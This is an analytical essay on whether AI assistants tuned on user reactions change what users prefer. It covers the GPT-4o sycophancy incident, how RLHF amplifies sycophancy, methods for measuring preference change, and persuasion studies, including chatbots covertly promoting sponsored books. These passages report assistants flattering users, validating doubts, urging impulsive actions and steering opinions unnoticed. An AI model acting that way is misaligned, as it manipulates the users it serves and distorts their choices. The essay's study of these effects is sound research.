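The sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, is an example from a released product. OpenAI said the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

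The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's tentative explanation was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably made the sycophancy worse. Because so many things changed at once, the update is a poor test of how much the thumbs data contributed.

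Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the favourable reactions of users who had tried the model. Those users may have seen the replies accurately and liked them, or been misled by them. Either is more likely than a change in their preferences in so short a time.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people soon tire of, but it could also reward an assistant for making users easier to satisfy. The remedy therefore also requires measuring changes in users' preferences.

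OpenAI remained interested in user reactions. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, report that Altman, the chief executive, told staff in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Training on such signals had increased the number of daily users, and Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of that training.

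Personal notes by ziyunli, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, contain further passages from the same article. According to these passages, GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to training on side-by-side choices like Joan's, which ChatGPT prompted users to make millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on user signals had hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, and some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

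OpenAI's public position in 2026 combines warmth with a willingness to disagree. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth in mind, and that users could now adjust how warm the chatbot was. By October, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian news report *Egy korszak véget ér*. Neither report settles how far OpenAI still uses people's reactions as a training reward, which is different from listening to their complaints about tone.

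The people who asked for GPT-4o's warmth may always have liked a warm manner, or a year of using the model may have shifted their preferences toward one. Their requests would look the same in both cases, and there was no comparison group that had spent that year with a less warm model.

### A taste that is already there

An assistant may gain from sycophancy without changing its users. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 500 American adults to discuss a personal situation with three assistants, for three turns each. All three ran on the same GPT-4o model, but one affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral, and one challenged them. The assistants' labels didn't reveal which was which, and their order was random.

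When participants were asked which assistant they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected from random choice. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who chose another assistant to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often called its advice objective.

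This is good evidence that people react more favourably to sycophancy in conversations about personal problems, but weaker evidence about their informed preferences, because they can't learn from nine turns of chat how the advice will work out. Also, 227 of the 500 chose one of the other assistants, so a developer who followed the majority would give many people an assistant they liked less.

Training can turn a modest leaning into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe an idealised form of training on human feedback as a reweighting of the replies that the model already gives:

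π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

Here π_base is the original model's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, π* is the probability after training, r is the reward and β is how strongly training favors high-reward replies. Training changes the probability of a reply most when the original model was undecided. For example, if agreeing with a user's false belief always earns one point more than correcting it, and β is 1, a model that used to agree 30% of the time will now agree 54% of the time, while one that used to agree 1% of the time will still agree less than 3% of the time.

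Strong training can also increase agreement even when corrections earn more on average, if a few agreeable replies score extremely well. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration. They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement, just large enough to keep agreement from rising above the original model's level. Their analysis holds the reward r fixed, so sycophancy can grow this way without any change in people's preferences.

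Assistants have also become more relationship-seeking, meaning they do more to invite a personal bond, for instance by claiming feelings or talking about themselves. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated how relationship-seeking the replies were on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21).

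Training on user reactions would explain this trend, but so would several other things. Companies may have designed friendlier characters on purpose or copied a popular rival. Newer models may have learned this warmth from other chatbots' writing. The judge may detect warmth more readily in the style of models from its own generation. Users may also have independently come to prefer warmer chatbots, and developers may have responded to that preference.

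Separating these explanations would require comparing versions of one model that differ only in whether user reactions counted in training. Meta's test made that comparison for heart reactions. The versions trained on hearts were more cheerful, but they asked roughly half as many follow-up questions and were quicker to end the conversation.

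## Choosing a measure of preference change

Meta's researchers counted heart reactions from users, but the chatbot could get more of these by saying goodbye. A better measure would change when, and only when, people's rankings of replies change. The candidates are satisfaction ratings, stated intentions, choices between stored replies, willingness to pay for an assistant or to give it up, and behaviour outside the chat. All of them can change for other reasons, some of which are easier to rule out than others.

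### Satisfaction ratings

Ratings are easy to collect, but they measure how much someone liked a reply at the time, which is different from wanting, the drive to go back for more. Kirk and colleagues tracked liking and wanting separately in their month-long trial.

The larger problem is that a rating combines the quality of the reply, the user's taste and the user's way of using the scale. Suppose Joan scores replies out of 10 and cares only about accuracy and agreeableness:

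rating = a + b × [(1 − w) × accuracy + w × agreeableness]

Joan sees each reply as having some level of accuracy and agreeableness, each from 0 to 10. Her taste is w, the weight she gives to agreeableness. In her use of the rating scale, a is her general generosity and b is how far apart she rates good and bad replies. In January, a typical reply has accuracy 4 and agreeableness 8. With w at 0.5, a at 0 and b at 1, she rates it 6.

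By July she gives typical replies a 7. The table shows three possible reasons. It also shows how she would rate two stored replies: a copy of the agreeable January reply, and a careful one with accuracy 8 and agreeableness 5.

| | Typical current reply | Stored agreeable reply | Stored careful reply | Stored reply she prefers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 6 | 6 | 6.5 | Careful |
| July, if new replies are more accurate (4 → 6) | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | Careful |
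| July, if her taste changed (w from 0.5 to 0.75) | 7 | 7 | 5.75 | Agreeable |
| July, if she became more generous (a from 0 to 1) | 7 | 7 | 7.5 | Careful |

A developer who has only Joan's ratings of current replies sees a rise from 6 to 7 in every case. Better prompting and a mistaken belief that the assistant's figures are right would both produce results like those in the first July row. Falling ratings are no easier to interpret, because an assistant that taught Joan to insist on sources might then get lower scores from her.

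Ratings may also rise regardless of what the assistant does. In the repeated-session experiment from *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every condition came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, and felt closer to it. A company that tested only one version of the chatbot could easily have attributed the increase to its design.

### When the scale or the question changes

Health researchers have studied this problem for decades, because seriously ill people sometimes report a better quality of life than their condition would suggest. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, use the definition that Sprangers and Schwartz proposed in 1999. Response shift is a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation, and it takes three forms:

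- Recalibration is a change in the person's internal standard. A 7 from Joan used to mean "I could send this as it is" and now means "better than usual".
- Reprioritisation is a change in how much the parts of the thing rated matter. Tone now counts for more in her overall satisfaction.
- Reconceptualisation is a new definition of the thing rated. "Helpful" used to mean that the figures were right, and now it means that she felt supported.

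Recalibration can hide a real change as well as create an apparent one. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* describes patients who were recovering from surgery but reported no improvement, possibly because their standards had risen.

Sawatzky and colleagues reviewed 150 studies, mostly to find out how common and how large these effects are. Researchers had detected response shift in 130 of the studies, but in only 16% of the 4,868 effects they tested. Median effects were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations for recalibration and rarely above 0.15 for the other two forms. The effects may be smaller for Joan, because using a chatbot is a milder experience than having chemotherapy, but the preference shifts that researchers hope to detect may also be small.

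Only some response shift is error in this setting. A doctor judging whether a treatment improved a patient's life has to allow for reprioritisation. But if Joan gives more weight to tone and now ranks agreeable replies higher, her preferences have shifted, and a method that removed all response shift would remove that finding. Recalibration does need to be removed. Reconceptualisation may or may not be a preference shift, since Joan might redefine "helpful" and still choose the same replies. Interviews may not separate the last two forms, which often occurred together in the 14 studies that *Response shifting* reviewed.

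One remedy is a retrospective baseline rating, which health researchers call a then-test. At follow-up, patients rate their current state and re-rate their earlier one. Suppose Joan gave January's replies a 6 in January, but in July she says they deserved a 7. Her scale has moved up by a point, so a 7 for July's replies means no improvement. This assumes that she remembers January accurately and applies the same standard to both July ratings. Showing her the old replies would solve the memory problem, but it would not show whether her taste had changed or she had become a more generous rater, because the stored agreeable reply in the table goes from 6 to 7 in both cases.

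Another remedy is an anchoring vignette, a description of a hypothetical patient that people rate at each date. The description stays the same, so any change in its rating comes from the rater. The method assumes that people read the description the same way each time and judge it by the standard they apply to themselves. Sawatzky and colleagues list a changed rating as a sign of reprioritisation, but it could also result from people rating more or less generously than before.

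Replies that score the same for accuracy and agreeableness could avoid this problem. Under the rating formula, a reply that scores 5 for both is worth 5 to Joan whatever weight she puts on each, so a change in her rating would show that she was using the scale differently. Two such replies, one poor and one good, would be enough to estimate both a and b. However, the researcher would have to know which qualities matter to Joan and score them in units she would accept.

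In statistical tests of measurement invariance, users answer several questions at each date, perhaps about clarity, accuracy and tone, and a model treats the answers as signs of one underlying satisfaction. The researcher then checks whether each answer has the same relation to that satisfaction at both dates. If Joan gives higher marks for tone at the same level of overall satisfaction, the researcher classes the change as recalibration. If tone becomes more closely tied to overall satisfaction, the researcher classes the change as reprioritisation, or as reconceptualisation if the two were unrelated before. These tests assume that at least some questions keep their meaning. If Joan became one point more generous on every question, the researcher would mistake this for greater satisfaction.

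Checking that people answer consistently doesn't help much either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can answer very consistently while answering a different question from the one intended. They recommend interviewing people about how they understand the criteria. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* identifies the underlying difficulty, which is that self-reports can't be calibrated against a standard of known accuracy the way a thermometer can in a laboratory.

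### Stated intentions

Researchers can also ask people what they would choose in future, for instance whether Joan would rather take her next pricing problem to an agreeable assistant or a blunt one. The question takes a few seconds to answer and can cover situations that have not come up yet. But her answer reflects her plans and how she sees herself, and both can differ from what she would do.

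The timing of the question matters. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) acknowledges that when participants choose a future partner straight after a conversation, their answers may reflect the conversation they just had instead of a lasting change. Some might also ask for the opposite of what they want if they think the experimenters will give them the other option. Wording also matters. In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants at the start about "an AI chatbot" in general and each week about the chatbot they were using. They left the first answer out of their model of the weekly answers because the two questions measured different things.

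People may also know little about their own preferences. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.11 between stated preferences and actual choices among people comfortable with AI. Among people uncomfortable with it, the correlation was −0.55, meaning they tended to choose the opposite of what they had described. If months of use made people more comfortable with AI, their stated preferences might move closer to their choices even if their choices stayed the same.

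Stated preferences provide evidence over a long period. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 530 people who had described in November 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. By September 2025, the share of them using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. When shown their old descriptions, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Just under half edited them, mostly in small ways. The only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% to 50%.

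This is some evidence against a dramatic change over 22 months, but the test was lenient. People easily agree with their own words, and a person could keep a general wish such as "be honest with me" even if their tolerance for bluntness changed a lot. The test also had no comparison group of people who had not used assistants.

### Choices between fixed test pairs

A fixed test pair consists of two stored replies to the same prompt, which users rate on several dates. The replies never change, so improvements in the assistant can't affect the result. A user who rates more generously adds the same amount to both ratings, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. In the table of Joan's ratings, her choice between the stored replies changes only when her taste changes.

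Beliefs can still affect the choice, so researchers should tell Joan which figures are correct before she chooses. The replies in a pair should be similar in length, because in PRISM-X each extra 100 characters in an opening reply multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 1.6. Their left-right order should be random. Choosing can itself change a preference, since people often value an option more highly after picking it, according to the research that Kanwal and Tran review. To reduce this effect, researchers can create a large pool of pairs and give each person different ones in January and July.

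The main weakness is noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten people judged the same stored pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had originally thought one reply much better and 59% where they had thought it slightly better. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but changes in taste over three days are unlikely to explain a different answer in about a third of comparisons.

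Joan's agreeable choices rose from 8 in 20 to 13. If she were indifferent and picked at random, her count would still change by five or more in either direction about 15% of the time. Twenty choices are too few to show a change in one person, so the method works best for averages across many users.

Having people judge pairs isn't very expensive. The judges in that experiment received $14 an hour for about half an hour, which included putting together a profile of themselves. Preparing good pairs takes more work. Pairs based on a user's own questions mean more to that user, but they go out of date. For example, pairs about Joan's wedding client are out of date by July because the client is already married.

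Fixed pairs also allow a direct test of the easier-to-please hypothesis:

1. For each prompt, store a cheap reply and an expensive one, such as the output of a small model and that of a large one. Record what each cost to produce.
2. Have independent experts grade both replies. Keep the pairs in which the expensive reply is better, and show users the facts behind the grades.
3. Ask users to choose before they start using an assistant.
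4. Assign them at random to an assistant tuned on user reactions or to a comparison assistant.
5. Ask them to choose again after some months.

If C is the share of choices that go to the cheap reply, the result is

(C after − C before, tuned assistant) − (C after − C before, comparison assistant)

A positive number means that the tuned assistant left people easier to please than the comparison assistant did, and a negative number means harder to please. The experts' grades and the production costs, both recorded before anyone uses the assistant, provide the independent measure of "easier" needed to test the hypothesis.

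Suppose 300 users of the tuned assistant produce these results, each judging ten pairs at each date:

| | January | July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating of their own assistant's replies | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Average rating of the cheap stored replies | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Average rating of the expensive stored replies | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Cheap reply chosen | 40% | 41% |

Satisfaction has risen by 0.8 points. Half of that rise also appears in the ratings of the stored replies, which have not improved, so it probably comes from more generous scoring. The other half probably comes from a better assistant or better prompts. The choices have moved by only one point, which is well within the margin of error for 3,000 choices at each date. A natural drift towards expensive replies could still be hiding a shift, so the test needs the comparison assistant. The pairs also measure only the contrast built into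 them. For example, pairs that differed in accuracy would not detect a new taste for bullet points.

### Willingness to pay, or to give up access

A dollar is worth roughly the same in January and July, so willingness to pay can be compared across months. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues asked participants for the most they would pay per week for each of four models, up to $10. To remove the incentive to bid low, they used a procedure that draws a price at random and has the participant buy at that price if it is no higher than the bid. A low bid can therefore only make the participant miss a worthwhile purchase. Participants bid $0.43 a week more for a model trained on their own past ratings than for a generic one.

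Nobody in that experiment actually paid, so the bids may be less careful than real ones. Bids and ratings agreed on participants' favourite model in 72% of cases. Prices can also disagree with choices, as when Slovic's casino players chose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

Offering Joan money to go without her assistant for a week would give a more realistic figure. But the smallest sum she would accept depends on her income, on rival products and on how much of her business she has organised around the assistant. By July it holds her menus and price lists, and she has become good at using it. That sum could triple without any change in how she ranks agreeable and blunt replies. A researcher could get closer to her preferences by comparing separate bids for an agreeable version and a blunt one, since much of what affects the value of having any assistant would cancel out.

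Real payments are costly in a large study. Taking the assistant away for a week also interrupts the exposure that the study is about.

### Behaviour outside the chat

If an assistant has changed how much Joan likes being corrected, the effect may show in what she does elsewhere. She might stop sending her quotes to her accountant, or hire a deputy who never argues. These choices matter more than a click, and she has little reason to adjust them for researchers.

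It is also the hardest evidence to interpret. Joan may have dropped the accountant because the assistant's sums are now reliable, because business is slow or because the accountant retired. Researchers would need diaries, interviews or access to her records, as well as her consent. They would also need enough participants for unrelated events to average out.

Even within a chat, people's behaviour is a weak guide to their stated preference. PRISM-X recorded which of four models people wrote to first after seeing the models' opening replies, and how much they wrote to each. The model that ranked first on these signals was the one people said they preferred in only 30% to 39% of cases, compared with about 25% for random picks. People may write more to a model because they like it, or because it has not yet answered the question.

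### How much preferences move anyway

Any of these measures will show some movement over six months, so a study needs an estimate of how much to expect. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected useful data while building *HorizonBench*, a test of whether AI models notice when a user's preferences have changed. To make their simulated users realistic, they surveyed 160 real people seven times over 13 weeks.

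In every survey, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences on topics such as spicy food, crowds, risk and planning. Each person also named something new they expected to do before the next survey, picked six preferences it might change and rated those as well. Two weeks later, they said whether they had done it and rated the six again.

Complete ratings were available for 470 events that had happened or were under way. After 17.5% of these events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). This share depends heavily on how large a move must be to count. The last column of the table illustrates what noise alone could produce if no preferences changed and two ratings of the same preference differed by a random amount, with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

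| Smallest move that counts | Events after which two to five ratings moved that much | Expected from noise alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 69.6% | 87% |
| 2 points | 45.7% | 46% |
| 3 points | 17.5% | 4% |
| 4 points | 6.6% | Under 1% |

That amount of noise is plausible. In *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022) gave 416 people the same personality questionnaire twice, 13 days apart. For single questions, the median correlation between the two answers was 0.65. If ratings in the HorizonBench surveys were equally reliable and had a standard deviation of about 1.55 points across people, the noise would be the size assumed in the table. Scales for people's values aren't much steadier. *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* found correlations of 0.60 to 0.69 after five weeks.

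Noise of this kind could explain all the two-point moves, but few of the three-point ones. Large moves seem to be concentrated in particular events or people. Real changes would produce that pattern, and so would a few participants who answered carelessly. Rating noise also isn't always bell-shaped. Ghafouri and colleagues found someone who rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

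Li and colleagues report no test-retest figure, but they have released their data, so others could check how much of the measured change the events caused. One check would use the planned events that never took place, which they left out of their estimate. Preferences linked to a cancelled event should change only through noise and whatever else was happening in the person's life. If 10% of cancelled events passed the three-point test, the events would account for only about 7.5 of the 17.5 percentage points.

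The other check uses the 52 recurring preferences. Noise lowers the correlation between any two surveys by about the same amount, whereas lasting changes accumulate and lower it further as the surveys get further apart. If the correlation were 0.65 after two weeks and 0.58 after twelve, most of the disagreement would be noise. The personality data show a similar pattern. Henry and colleagues cite an earlier study with a longer version of the questionnaire, in which single questions still had an average correlation of 0.56 after seven months.

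The 17.5% is not a general rate of change, because participants had picked preferences they expected the event to affect. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. None of the figures concern preferences between an assistant's replies.

Noise also creates a trap for anyone who follows selected users. People who give an extreme rating have often overshot their usual answer, so their next rating tends to be closer to the average. If μ is the group's average, r is the test-retest correlation and the spread of ratings stays the same, someone who first answers x will on average answer

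μ + r(x − μ)

the next time. Suppose a developer worries about users who value blunt criticism, and follows those who rated its importance at 7 when the average was 4. With r at 0.65, their next rating will average 5.95. They will seem to have softened by a full point, even if the assistant had no effect and they never changed their minds. Users who started at 1 will seem to have developed a taste for criticism.

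If the developer selects a comparison group by the same rule, its answers will shift by the same amount, and the developer can subtract that shift. Alternatively, the developer can ask the question twice before anyone uses the assistant, choose users by their first answer, and measure change from their second.

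## What persuasion experiments say about the size and duration of effects

Researchers need a rough idea of how large a preference shift might be before they try to detect it amid this noise. The best available evidence comes from persuasion experiments, in which people state an opinion before and after talking to a chatbot. Most of them concern politics or matters of fact, and most test a single conversation.

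### The effect of one conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes to one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. Compared with a control group, people who talked to the March 2025 version of GPT-4o ended up 11.8 points closer to that position. The August 2024 version, which was probably about the same size but had different later training, moved people 8.6 points.

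To make models more persuasive, the researchers also trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, they generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, though commercial models gained less than a point on average. The method resembles tuning on user reactions, with opinion change in place of a thumbs-up, and it can evidently increase a model's effect on people, at least within a conversation.

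Giving the models information about each participant added only 0.4 points. But that information was a short profile and an explanation of the participant's initial view, so the result may not apply to an assistant that has been reading a user's messages for six months.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. The conversations shifted more than 2,300 participants' opinions of the candidates by around 2 to 3 points out of 100, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). People who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were also 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who had talked to the pro-Trump one. Similar comparisons before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland found larger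 differences, of roughly 6 to 10 points.

More recent models have larger effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them with human persuaders, including world champion debaters. The models moved opinions on British policies by 13.9 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters. The models lost this advantage when the researchers made the models write at human length and speed.

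All of these models were used to persuade, whereas Joan's assistant is mostly helping her work out the cost of a buffet. For planning purposes, 10 points is therefore a generous estimate of the effect of an ordinary conversation.

### How much remains later

The first well-known result on duration came from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which GPT-4 argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was no higher two months later. Costello and other colleagues have since found that models can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs.

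*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) also found no fading after 14 days in an experiment with 400 people, but its margin of error is wide enough that about half the effect could have faded. Experiments on political opinions and donations have mostly found substantial fading.

| Experiment | Outcome | Time to follow-up | Share of effect remaining |
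| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intellectual humility | Self-rated humility | 14 days | About 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement with policies | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | Preference between candidates | Over 1 month | 26%, not statistically significant |
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | About 100% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donation to a charity | About 4.5 months | None detectable |
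| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Agreement with policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The longest follow-up, which was not preregistered, began in September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their opinions, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). In the donation experiment, people who had just talked to a model gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group did. When they got another £1 months later, the researchers could not detect any effect.

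The figure for Lin and colleagues is lower than the 34% usually quoted. They obtained 34% by checking whether the people who had moved most right after the conversation were also furthest from their starting point a month later, adjusting for that starting point. This method has a weakness when answers are noisy. Even if the chatbot changed nobody's mind and each person answered the same question three times with some random error, the second answer would still help predict the third, because both reflect the same underlying opinion.

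The size of this problem depends on how noisy the opinion measurements are. In the control group of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with voice conversations, opinions before and after correlated at 0.94. If the remaining variation were independent error and opinions were otherwise stable, Lin and colleagues' method would give an estimate of 48% persistence even when there had been no effect. Their simulations could not reveal this because they included random error only at the follow-up. People probably remember and repeat some of their answers within a session, so the real bias may be smaller. Still, the direct comparison between groups is safer, and it gave an estimate of 26%.

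The fading also seems to slow. If 39% of an effect remained after one month and it kept fading at that rate, less than 0.01% would remain after ten months. In the 2026 follow-up, 14% remained. This suggests that much of the effect disappears within weeks, but a small part, which matters most for a study lasting several months, lasts much longer. The comparison is rough because the experiments and models were different.

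### Influence without an argument

An assistant can change people's opinions without making an explicit argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had secretly set to favour one side. Its suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

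*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, 2026) extended this to topics such as the death penalty, with 2,582 participants. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a 1-to-5 scale, even among people who did not accept the suggested text. That is an eighth of the scale's range, similar in size to the effect of an openly persuasive conversation. Warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

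Researchers deliberately biased the assistants in these experiments, but in *The AI's Poker Face*, voice conversations shifted opinions even when the model had no instructions to persuade.

An assistant can also influence users through sycophancy, which doesn't require it to have a position of its own. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version affirmed what they had done and the other did not. On seven-point scales, people whose actions were affirmed rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again for similar problems.

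The experiment compared two assistants, so it cannot show whether the sycophantic one made people less willing to apologise or the other made them more willing. It also had no later follow-up. Users of the sycophantic version were more willing to return, but each person used only one version. Their willingness reflects a reaction to that version, and is weaker evidence that they prefer flattery to criticism.

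### Choosing a book

Shopping experiments measure choices instead of opinions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book to receive. The researchers secretly chose a random fifth of the catalogue to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to an AI model.

| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book |
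| --- | --- |
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% |

This is a very large effect on choice, but its implications for preference are less clear. Participants had not read the books, so the chatbot could change their choices by making a book sound more enjoyable than it was. Many may also have been nearly indifferent between several books, in which case a little persuasion would be enough.

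Salvi and colleagues then offered people a dollar in place of their book. About a third kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot. They conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction. However, a reader who learns that a book is sponsored learns nothing about its plot. A better test of preference would be to let people read a chapter of the promoted book and a chapter of a rival, then choose again.

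ProMarket describes an experiment in which shoppers who relied on conversational AI for advice tended to spend more without getting better products. This doesn't show that their preferences changed, because they may have believed that a higher price would get them what they already wanted.

### Beliefs or preferences?

Whether a conspiracy theory is true is a question of belief. Most of the other outcomes could change in either way:

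| Outcome | If a belief changed | If a preference changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support for a policy | She thinks it will cost less | She minds the cost less |
| Choice of candidate | He thinks her health plan will work | He cares more about health than tax |
| Willingness to apologise | She thinks she did nothing wrong | She cares less about the friendship |
| Donation | He thinks £1 will achieve more | He cares more about children abroad |
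| Choice of book | She expects a better plot | She has come to prefer thrillers |

Changed beliefs probably explain much of the shift in people's views on policies. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models were more persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence than when told to use stories or appeal to people's moral values. In the 2026 experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted almost 90% of the differences in persuasiveness between conditions. The number of accurate claims alone predicted less, so false claims seem to have contributed too.

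One small experiment comes closer to measuring values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above the middle of the nine-point scale, and for strictness if it was below. When the chatbot argued for leniency, ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later.

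Teng and colleagues suggest that the effect grew over those two weeks. But ratings in the control condition fell by the same 0.17 points, so the growth may have nothing to do with the chatbot. The design also pushed every rating towards the middle, and noise alone tends to move extreme ratings the same way. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Even so, a person may judge favouritism less harshly because the chatbot convinced them that it does little damage, which would be a change of belief rather than preference.

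To separate beliefs from preferences, researchers could give everyone the same fact-checked briefing before the last rating. If the groups differ by 12 points without the briefing and by 3 points with it, different information probably accounted for about 9 points. The other 3 may reflect a preference shift, but they could also reflect remaining differences in belief, because people can read a briefing without believing it.

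### Why the effects do not simply add up

Joan might have hundreds of conversations in six months. Part of each conversation's effect fades before the next one, so multiplying the effect of one conversation by the number of conversations does not give their total effect.

Suppose she rates the statement "a good adviser is a supportive one" from 0 to 100, and has one conversation a month that pushes her towards it. Let e be the effect of each conversation and ρ the share that remains when the next one begins. Right after conversation n, the total effect is

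e(1 − ρⁿ) / (1 − ρ)

which approaches e / (1 − ρ). If e is 10 points and ρ is 0.4, the total settles at 16.7 points. It drops to 6.7 just before each new conversation, so a survey's result would depend heavily on the day Joan took it.

This calculation assumes that effects fade at a constant rate, which the follow-ups contradict. A second version divides each 10-point effect into 1.4 points that never fade and 8.6 points that fade quickly, 30% of which remain after a month. It matches the 40% of the effect remaining after one month and the 14% remaining after many months.

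| Monthly conversations | Simple multiplication | Constant fading | A small part never fades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 30 | 15.6 | 16.2 |
| 6 | 60 | 16.6 | 20.7 |
| 12 | 120 | 16.7 | 29.1 |

Multiplication puts Joan past the end of a 100-point scale within a year. The other two versions give similar results for three months and then diverge, because the lasting part of the effect keeps accumulating. They would be hard to tell apart in a four-week trial. The size of the lasting part is also poorly known, since the confidence interval for the 2026 follow-up runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points.

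If effects fade at a constant rate and 40% remains after a month, daily conversations that each shifted a user by 10 points would produce a total shift that levels off at about 332 points, which is impossible. The effect of each conversation must therefore shrink as conversations accumulate, or be much smaller to begin with. If an ordinary daily chat shifted a user by a tenth of a point, the total would level off at about 3.3 points. None of these experiments could have detected a shift of a tenth of a point from one conversation.

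Habituation is one reason to expect effects to shrink. The tenth conversation on a subject will repeat many arguments from the first nine, and people who already agree have less room to shift their views. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people in long discussions with a model changed their stance less often as the discussion went on, and from turn 21 they mostly kept the same stance.

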